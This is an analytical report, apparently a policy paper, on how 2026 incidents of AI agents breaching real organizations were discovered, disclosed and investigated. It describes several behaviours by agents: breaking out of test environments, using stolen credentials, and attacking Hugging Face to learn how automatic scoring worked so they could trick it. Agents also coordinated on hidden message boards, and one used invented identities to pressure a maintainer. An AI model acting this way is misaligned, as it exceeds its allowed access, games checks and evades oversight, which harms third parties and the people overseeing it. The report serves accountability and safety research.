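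OpenAI sided with CAISI and discussed with officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power. A frontier developer might well prefer a civilian unit that knows its models to an intelligence agency that could decide they are too dangerous. David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow model releases no matter which office was in charge.

In August, Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing reports. CAISSI had still not resumed by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported on the centre. Even if a developer tells CAISSI about an incident, researchers and potential victims are therefore unlikely to learn of it from the centre, and may miss the same pattern in their own systems.

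### Moving CAISSI closer to the White House

On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to the story on CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. A senior Commerce official said that Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, had six months earlier invited Kratsios and Cairncross to co-manage the centre.

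In a November Associated Press article, two former officials said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to an unnamed White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI and instead pointed to Trump's new Super Intelligence Force.

Critics fear that the White House will politicize decisions about risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that officials could alter or tone down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, saw a wider effort to treat model safety as a matter of national security, which requires secrecy and leaves decisions to the executive. He thought this would overshadow risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

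Others argue that a unit closer to the president would have more prominence and perhaps more money. The move could also speed up incident reports. A developer's engineers already talk to CAISSI's staff about tests, and if those staff report to Kratsios, they could tell him about an incident within hours. Under the old arrangement, the news might have had to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department first.

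The critics' concern is reasonable, but the centre had little independence in the Commerce Department either. The White House removed a director and stopped the centre's publications while CAISI formally answered to Lutnick. The move would make the White House's influence more direct. It would not give anyone new power over developers, because neither Kratsios nor Cairncross has any to share with CAISSI's officials.

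### The suspension of Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two of Anthropic's models. Lutnick did this through an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export without one. The letter covered Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at exploiting software flaws, and Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards for public use.

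Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model to another country or give any "foreign person" access, according to the text of the letter quoted by News Times (2026). This applied even inside the United States, where export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreigner as a "deemed export", so Anthropic's own foreign employees lost access. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

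In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. The Commerce Department relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*. The stated concern was that military intelligence officers in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in Kim's *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (2026).

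These events began with a report to the government. The government said that a "trusted partner" had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were "simple" and that similar ones worked on other publicly available models. Public accounts of the suspension do not mention a victim, so the report described a weakness in a product, which most definitions would not count as an incident.

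The government relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June a second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations without a licence. The letter said Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for the models, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, 18 days after imposing them. He said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

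The government has no mandatory approval process, so "approve" is an odd word to use, but Executive Order 14409 doesn't forbid such action. Section 3(c) rules out a licensing power only under the order's own section on frontier models, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. The Commerce Department can therefore restrict a model under export law while the White House describes its review of models as voluntary. Developers will presumably consider this when deciding whether to volunteer for that review.

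OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners after a mere request from the government, although Altman complained about "the government picking the customers", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*.

The Commerce Department can also act with few checks inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not formally reviewed the Anthropic decision and were not required to, according to S&P Global (2026). The government had not released the original order when Just Security published *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, so outside lawyers had to rely on the company's description.

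An export letter would be a clumsy response to an accident like the one in July. It restricts who may receive a model, but OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, before anyone outside the company had received the research model that did most of the hacking. American staff could have kept running the same test under such a letter. A licence requirement also doesn't by itself oblige a company to explain what its agents did or hand over its logs, although the threat of one might persuade it to. The threat might also persuade a company to keep quiet, since Anthropic lost the use of its two best models for over two weeks after somebody else reported a weakness in one of them.

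## What do developers disclose on their own, and how soon?

Developers still disclosed incidents later in 2026, despite Anthropic's trouble with export controls in June. They mostly told the owners of the affected computers. Where the dates are known, they did so within days or weeks of discovering what their models had done, though often months after the event. Public accounts rarely show that a developer told a government, unless the owner was a government agency.

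A disclosure is voluntary if no law required the developer to report the incident. Some of these disclosures may not have been voluntary, but it is hard to tell because companies seldom publish their lawyers' view of which laws apply.

The table gives delays in calendar days, as a range where only the month is known.

| Incident | Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to victim or authority | Publication | Event to notice | Discovery to notice | Event to publication |
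|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | From 9 July | 20 July | 20 July | 21 July | 11 | 0 | 12 |
| Anthropic: three organizations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (one not yet reached by 30 July) | 30 July | 88–117 | 3 | 91–120 |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 24 September, by the prime minister | 84 | 10–40 | 98 |
| OpenAI: US Census Bureau and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Summer | Unknown | In the weeks before 25 September | 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
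| Developer unconfirmed: US Education Department | 17 June | Unknown | 25 September, by outside researchers | 25 September | 100 | Unknown | 100 |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Unknown | Unknown | Early September, by Reuters | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: images from ChatGPT users | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 25 September | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google: Gemini | May | Unknown | Unknown | September, after a press report | Unknown | Unknown | 93–152 |
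| Meta | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | August | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI: New South Wales government | Unknown | Unknown | Week before 6 October | By 6 October | Within 2 (starting point unclear) | Unknown | Unknown |

### Anthropic's three organizations

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its agents' role at Hugging Face, Anthropic began checking the records of its own hacking tests. It stopped all such tests that day because some records suggested that its model, Claude, had reached the internet. By the next day, staff had established that Claude models had broken into the computers of three organizations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

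On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular, the company that had provided the test environment, and tried to notify all three organizations. By the time it published its account on 30 July, it had reached two of them, neither of which had noticed anything.

Anthropic published quickly, six days after discovering the intrusions, but it had failed to notice the earliest ones, from April, for about three months. In the most serious case, Claude took login credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software that Claude had published online ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. Anthropic concedes that monitoring the tests as they ran, or reading the records more thoroughly, might have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

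Anthropic says it told the operators of the website where the malicious software appeared and arranged an outside review with METR. It does not mention notifying any government. The company may have contacted officials privately, and it would have known whom to call, because Claude Mythos 5, the model that published the software, was one of the two that the Commerce Department had restricted in June.

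### The Medicare portal

On 18 June an unreleased OpenAI model got into the non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. According to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, OpenAI was using the model in internal training and testing, and had asked it to research public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had difficulty getting the figures, it ran commands on the government's system, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files there. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached medical records or data about individual patients.

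OpenAI learned of the access in August, while reviewing its training after the Hugging Face break-in. It did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. That was 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI learned of it.

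The public learned of the Medicare incident two weeks later from the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. He also raised the incident at the United Nations General Assembly. OpenAI could have announced it on 16 September, when it published six reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, but none of them covered the Medicare case. OpenAI may have been waiting for the Australians to secure the portal. That would be a reasonable ground for not telling the public, but it would not explain the weeks before the email.

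Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to come. Kwon apologized and said, "Our response here was not good enough." Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reported that the committee's chair, the Labor MP Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI had not sent its email.

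Kwon gave the committee two reasons for OpenAI's conduct. The company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts instead of calling ministers, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. The email was a poor way to tell a government that a foreign company's AI had been inside its health insurance system, but it may have seemed routine to its senders, because people often report software flaws by writing to a public address.

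Kwon said OpenAI would now notify the affected party at once, even if it did not fully understand what had happened. He gave the example of a hack involving the New South Wales government the week before the hearing, which OpenAI had reported within 48 hours. He credited new monitoring, which raises an alarm during a test if a model uses the internet in a way it should not.

By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. It had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide and was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting because a requirement would set "clear expectations".

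### American government websites

The day after Albanese's announcement, The New York Times reported that AI agents had also behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. One OpenAI agent had found login credentials online and used them to retrieve publicly available Census Bureau data. Others had copied public information from the SEC's website and shared it on an online forum. OpenAI confirmed both cases, denied that either was a breach and said it had notified the agencies "in recent weeks", according to the Hindustan Times article *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. The Commerce Department, which includes the Census Bureau, said the agent had obtained no private data, and the SEC said it knew of no unauthorized access to non-public information. OpenAI had also told Chicago that its technology had taken public information from a city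 website.

It is less clear who was responsible for the attempt on the Education Department. On 17 June, agents made more than 200,000 requests to a department website and tried unsuccessfully to get around its protections. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, told the department on 25 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026). The New York Times had attributed the activity Transluce found to an OpenAI agent, but Transluce later said it did "not confidently attribute these attempts to OpenAI". OpenAI was still investigating. The agents seem to have been looking for the answer to a question in a Google benchmark, but this doesn't show whose agents they were, because developers can test their models on other companies' benchmarks.

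*AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) also describes a failed attempt on Library and Archives Canada. It reports that agents probed websites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes in violation of the sites' rules. The researchers found no case in their data where agents had obtained non-public information. Under the OECD's definitions, much of this activity would probably count as a hazard or not count at all, although using someone else's login credentials is clearly an unauthorized action.

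No developer had publicly accepted responsibility for probing the White House's website when the researchers published their findings. The White House therefore could not confirm who had sent the agents without a developer's logs. Hugging Face had faced the same problem in July, on a much larger scale.

### Meta, Google and the cases OpenAI kept quiet

Meta disclosed an incident in August. Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had been involved in one in May, but only after a press report. The public record doesn't show when either company discovered what had happened, or whether it told an authority.

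The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* groups Meta with Anthropic and Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, as companies that reported incidents months after they happened. Anthropic did not know of the break-ins for nearly all of that time. Without a discovery date for Meta or Google, outsiders can't tell whether those companies noticed their incidents late or delayed reporting them. The difference matters to governments because better monitoring might help a company that notices late, while a company that delays reporting may need a legal deadline.

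The clearest case of a company not disclosing an incident it knew about is OpenAI's. In the spring, its agents hijacked a dormant German wiki, a website that visitors can edit. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI officials had known about the hijacking and chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour the company had already reported.

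OpenAI had been disclosing security incidents but treating misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits, as a separate category. SiliconANGLE reported that the company had handled the Hugging Face case as a security incident and the wiki case as another example of misalignment that its research had already documented. OpenAI acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and promised to write one.

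OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after third parties had reported it. On the day it confirmed the Census Bureau and SEC cases, it confirmed 53 instances in which its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images to image-hosting sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*.

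### What the companies have promised

OpenAI has made no general promise to tell governments about incidents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European requirements, commits the company to checking whether the law requires a report and whether any other outreach is "advisable, including under any voluntary commitments". Where no law applies, the company decides whether to report. OpenAI plans to base its reports on its investigation and repairs. This is a sensible way to get the facts right, but without a legal deadline it could easily lead to the kind of delay that Kwon apologized for in Sydney. The framework's list of ways to detect an incident includes "notification from regulators or the press", so OpenAI evidently expects outsiders to know first in some cases.

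Its newer policy deals with disclosure to the public. On 16 September, shortly after the wiki report, the company published OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then decide whether to publish it. The policy has three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*:

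- cases that are ready for disclosure, which OpenAI aims to publish within six business days;
- cases that need a minor investigation, with a target of 12 business days;
- complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company, with no fixed timetable.

OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in would have gone on the track for complex cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case presumably would have too. The policy is therefore strictest about the incidents that outsiders least need to hear about quickly.

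The targets would still be an improvement for lesser cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited until it could put several cases into one report. Among the cases for which Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates, OpenAI discovered the most recent on 9 August, 38 days before publication, and the oldest on 25 May, 114 days before. In one of these cases, a model had uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite it as a source. If this is the file upload that The Indian Express dates to October 2025, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it and almost four more to tell the public.

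OpenAI also said it was working on ways to report safety, security and misalignment incidents to the US government. This would be separate from the public reports, and in September it was still a proposal.

The companies' joint promises are looser. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish how they manage severe risks and, as appropriate, to give trusted bodies such as their home governments the details they could not publish. The commitments mainly concern how a company assesses a model and when it should hold one back, and they set no deadline for reporting an incident.

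The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has an agreement for members to share with one another information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. A warning through the Forum could help a developer find the same fault in its own tests, but the agreement does not oblige anyone to pass the warning to a government. Anthropic says it began its July review in response to OpenAI's public announcement, and mentions no earlier warning from another company. OpenAI had clear warning signs by 5 July, so it might have had something to share more than two weeks before Anthropic started looking.

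### What "tens of thousands of incidents" means

On 26 September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Its unnamed sources used "incident" to mean any case in which a model took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These included attempts to get around safeguards, evade monitoring or hijack websites, in internal tests and in the real world. The total included failed attempts, and some cases came from tests in which the companies deliberately tried to make a model misbehave. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm.

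Such totals depend heavily on how many tests a company runs. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it had no other way to complete the task. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 incidents, possibly without harming anyone. In the July review, by contrast, Anthropic found that 6 of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, had led to a break-in at a real organization.

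A government would want to hear about the six. Most of the 15,000 would be bad test results, and an agency that received each one as a separate report would have trouble finding the break-ins among them. The Axios figure is still worrying, because some of the cases happened outside the companies' computers and many had not yet become public. But it can't be compared with the number of rows in the table, and the sources did not say how many cases had a victim.

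### Reasons to tell and reasons to wait

A developer that discloses an incident early may keep the trust of customers and officials. Kwon told the Australian committee that OpenAI had work to do to "rebuild trust". Investors may also prefer a company that seems candid, and Financial Express linked OpenAI's new reporting policy to its delayed plan to sell shares to the public.

Early disclosure also lets the company give its own account first. Anthropic's July post described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", blaming the test set-up more than the model. Many readers would have learned the facts and that interpretation together. OpenAI lost this advantage in the Medicare case, where the prime minister spoke first. It had more control over its account of the Hugging Face break-in. In August it gave new details on stage at the Black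 Hat security conference (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*), weeks before it published a written report.

If the victim or a journalist is likely to find out anyway, the company gains little by keeping quiet and may look worse later.

Developers also have practical reasons to wait. An early admission could help a prosecutor or someone suing the company. Breaking into computers is a crime in many countries, and the Australian government was considering whether the Medicare breach had broken its laws. An admission could also give an advantage to competitors that have had similar incidents and said nothing. And the first account may be wrong. There were about 50 petabytes of data to review, and Altman said OpenAI was trying to "balance our desire for transparency with gaining a clear understanding" of its agents' logs, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic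 Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*.

The table best fits the explanation that developers disclose incidents when they expect others to discover them. By the time OpenAI connected its agents with the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already announced the attack and held evidence pointing to OpenAI. OpenAI told the company the same day. Services Australia, which operates Medicare, apparently knew nothing and was not told for at least ten days. OpenAI said nothing about the dormant wiki until Reuters reported on it, and Google confirmed the Gemini case only after a press report.

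Severity could explain part of this pattern. Altman said OpenAI was prioritizing incidents by severity and considered the Hugging Face incident the worst. OpenAI also had an urgent practical reason to call Hugging Face, which might have needed to replace stolen credentials. The most serious incident was also the one the victim had already noticed, so the table cannot show whether severity or the victim's awareness mattered more.

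Anthropic is the main exception. Within three days of its own discovery, it told organizations that had noticed nothing, though it could probably have stayed silent for some time. A wish to keep trust and control the account seems to explain this better than fear of being found out, although journalists and officials were likely to ask every developer about its tests in the week after OpenAI's announcement.

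An unfinished investigation is a weak reason for a developer not to tell a victim. OpenAI told Hugging Face before it was certain, then took five more weeks to publish a technical report. It told New South Wales within 48 hours. Developers have a better reason to wait for more facts before reporting publicly, because a mistake in a public report could mislead many people or expose a victim whose systems are still open to attack.

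The table includes little about liability or competition, because a company is unlikely to announce that it kept quiet for fear of a lawsuit or a rival. OpenAI's change of practice in Australia suggests that pressure can outweigh such fears. The new monitoring helped too, but sending the Medicare email in August required no new technology.

### Cases that never reach the table

The table includes only incidents that were both discovered and made public. Developers and victims can both miss a break-in. The two organizations that Anthropic reached had missed theirs, and it seems Services Australia did too. Anthropic looked for break-ins in runs of its hacking tests where Claude could have accessed the internet, so that review would not have found break-ins during other kinds of work. It has since searched more widely. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that the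 company had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no breaches of Australian government websites.

Withheld cases are even harder to count. The public knows about OpenAI's silence on the wiki because Reuters found out. If no journalist discovers a withheld incident, outsiders cannot tell that it happened. OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations by October, but public accounts name only a small share of them. Some of those notices may concern trivial events, and several may stem from one episode, so they do not represent 100 missing incidents.

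The delays in the table probably also understate how long disclosure takes, because the slowest cases are not yet on record. If a developer discovers a June break-in next year, for example, the delay will be longer than any in the table.

Ranking the companies by their number of rows would also be unfair. OpenAI has the most, partly because it has had serious incidents and partly because it has spent a lot of money looking for them. A developer that never reads its logs would have no rows. To estimate how much is missing, someone other than the developer would have to choose which records to examine. In July, Anthropic and METR were discussing a review that would include access to all of Anthropic's transcripts, though the company had already searched them itself.

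## How else can a government find out?

A government can also learn of an AI incident without the developer choosing to report it, through a victim, its own tests, outside investigators, the developer's employees or an official inquiry. Most of these routes still require the developer's records for a full explanation. Several of the people who investigated incidents in 2026 also started only after OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in.

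### Victims

Hugging Face discovered the July attack with its own AI-assisted monitoring and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. But SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recounts that on 16 July Hugging Face could describe the attacker only as "an autonomous agent framework" apparently built on a tool for security research. Security firms, AI developers and criminals can all use such tools, so an investigator with only this description would have had many suspects.

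Public sources would not have shortened the delay much. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), a 20 July entry in the organisation's incident monitor, summarizes the attack without naming a developer.

Other victims may not notice anything. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its agents had also entered four accounts on four other online services, using login details that were already exposed on the internet. In two of them, the agents only read what was there. A login with the right password can easily look like the owner's, and if nothing in the account changes, the owner has little reason to call the police. OpenAI discovered the logins while reviewing its models' activity and said it would notify the owners of the services.

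### Government tests

On the morning of 28 July, staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, got an alert from their security monitoring. Data was leaving one of their test systems through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They soon found that an agent they were testing had tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project.

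According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise hacking. It had run seven models on them, 122 times in total. The agents had open access to the internet, and the institute had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous hacking activity. AISI tests models this way to measure the most they can do, though the public does not get them in this form.

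Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organizations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 therefore acted outside its limits in about one run in five, but this rate is a poor guide to how often it would do so elsewhere. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. The runs also influenced one another, because an agent left instructions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules.

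In the most serious attempt, the agent invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting its code. The attempt failed because the maintainer was careful and refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

Here, the government was in a developer's usual position. It was running the agents, held the records, and had to tell the people the agents had targeted. Its staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had already gone on for up to three days. AISI concedes it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert, having told GitHub beforehand. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second outside tester disclosed further cases the same day.

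A government test shows officials what a model does in that test, but not what the developer's own agents are doing at the same time. CAISSI's tests have the same limitation.

### Outside investigators

OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine how its agents behaved in the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt saw during six days at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They were not paid, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

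They found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

OpenAI had said in July that its models broke into Hugging Face to get the solutions to a test. After investigating, Wijk and his co-authors concluded that the agents instead seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scoring worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Many of the agents were already confident that their tasks were impossible. That motive is arguably worse news for officials, because they rely on test scores to judge how dangerous a model is.

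The investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. The agreed period, from 26 June to 13 July, left out the agents' earlier message boards, in use since May, and their later intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its internal investigation.

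OpenAI's choice of data also affected the investigators' report. It first supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, it added a much larger set, and they substantially revised their report. If they had stopped after two days, as originally planned, they would have worked from less than a quarter of the transcripts they eventually saw.

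Even then, three people could not read everything, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They could not rule out that these agents had misled them.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the investigators could state whether it had cut anything important. They wrote that it had cut nothing important apart from the redactions marked in the text. They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but a government inspector would not need to keep the company's goodwill in the same way.

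METR had proposed a broader kind of investigation that would also trace the behaviour back to a model's training. The Decoder reported that METR thought a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

In September, two developers promised outsiders more permanent access. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to embedded third-party evaluators in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI. An evaluator inside a company could notice an incident before anyone announces it. But the pledges are voluntary, and their value to a government depends largely on whether the evaluators may report to it without the company's permission.

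Some researchers can investigate without a developer's invitation because agents leave traces on public websites. Blumenthal (2026), a Democratic senator from Connecticut, wrote in a letter to Altman that outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. This appears to be the wiki incident that OpenAI had decided not to disclose. The researchers' work was easier because the agents named their developer.

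### Employees

Someone inside a company may know about a problem weeks before it becomes an incident. About a month before the alert of 27 June, an OpenAI team saw one agent using an improvised message board and others reaching the internet without permission, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. A member of that team could have warned an official about six weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

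California's SB 53 gives some of these employees legal protection. A frontier developer may not silence or punish covered employees who report certain dangers to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must reasonably believe either that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who had seen agents chatting on a message board in May might well have doubted that this qualified. Once the agents had broken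 into another company, California's general whistleblower law might have been more useful, because it protects employees who report suspected crimes to the authorities.

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would protect people who report a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI, without setting a minimum number of deaths or amount of damage. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) reported that most AI bills in Congress had not come to a vote in committee.

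For now, employees also talk to journalists or the public, but SB 53 does not protect those disclosures. One OpenAI employee told Time magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Blumenthal quoted the remark to Altman and asked him for a list of every such incident.

In September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, announced his resignation on X. He said that both companies cared more about beating their competitors than about safety. Lawmakers appeared to be responding partly to his warning when they sent OpenAI new demands that week, according to *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026), an Associated Press story in Business Standard. As the story reports it, Coxon criticized the companies' priorities and not a particular incident, so an agency could hardly have opened a case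 based on what he said.

### Official inquiries

Officials can also ask the developer directly, but the legal force of the question varies a great deal.

| Who asked | Date in 2026 | What they asked OpenAI for | Could they compel an answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| House cybersecurity subcommittee | 31 July | A briefing | Not by letter |
| Representative Greg Casar | 10 August | The agents' logs and answers to questions | No |
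| Alabama's attorney general | Late August | Not public | Yes, by subpoena |
| Senator Josh Hawley's subcommittee | 9 September | Answers to 16 questions, and documents | Not by letter |
| FTC | 14 October | Documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy | Yes, through a court if necessary |

Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but a letter from a chairman is only a request. The subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, sent the House letter (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). They were concerned that OpenAI had failed to detect the attack as it happened. They set no deadline and did not ask for documents.

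Casar's experience shows how little a member of Congress can do alone. OpenAI answered him on 31 August, a week late, and mostly referred him to material that was already public. Casar (2026) complained in reply that OpenAI had not released the logs or said how often its models had reached the internet without authorization. He had also asked whether the company had shared information about the incident with law enforcement or any government agency. "Your response names none," he wrote, so he still had no answer from OpenAI more than seven weeks after the break-in.

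Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs the Senate subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI why it had let its tests continue after signs of trouble. He also asked for every incident since the company's founding in which its agents had compromised a test environment or an outside system, and gave it until 1 October to respond. His letter drew on the METR and Redwood findings, but he argued that they were not enough, partly because the investigators could not query the main model, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*.

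On 10 September, Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, called on Altman to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess OpenAI's models. OpenAI's spokesman responded to both senators by pointing to the company's investigation and published report.

The FTC has much more power. It can send companies civil investigative demands, which are formal orders for evidence, and ask a federal court to enforce them if a company refuses to comply. The commission took early steps in its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. On 30 September a senior official told Reuters that the inquiry was industry-wide. On 14 October the commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands that were each more than 50 pages long. Axios learned this from one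 unnamed person, who also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify.

The FTC's inquiry has to stay within consumer protection law, which may not easily cover the break-in at Hugging Face alone, because no consumer was using the model that led the attack. The FTC could more easily ask whether a company had misled customers about the safety of its products, which may be why it wants marketing materials. Even a successful case might therefore reveal little about an incident that didn't involve customers.

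The commission also plans to question METR, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. METR and Redwood gave OpenAI a private report with more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30. The FTC could presumably obtain the private report through a formal demand. That would help it in this case, but the next developer might be more reluctant to give outsiders access.

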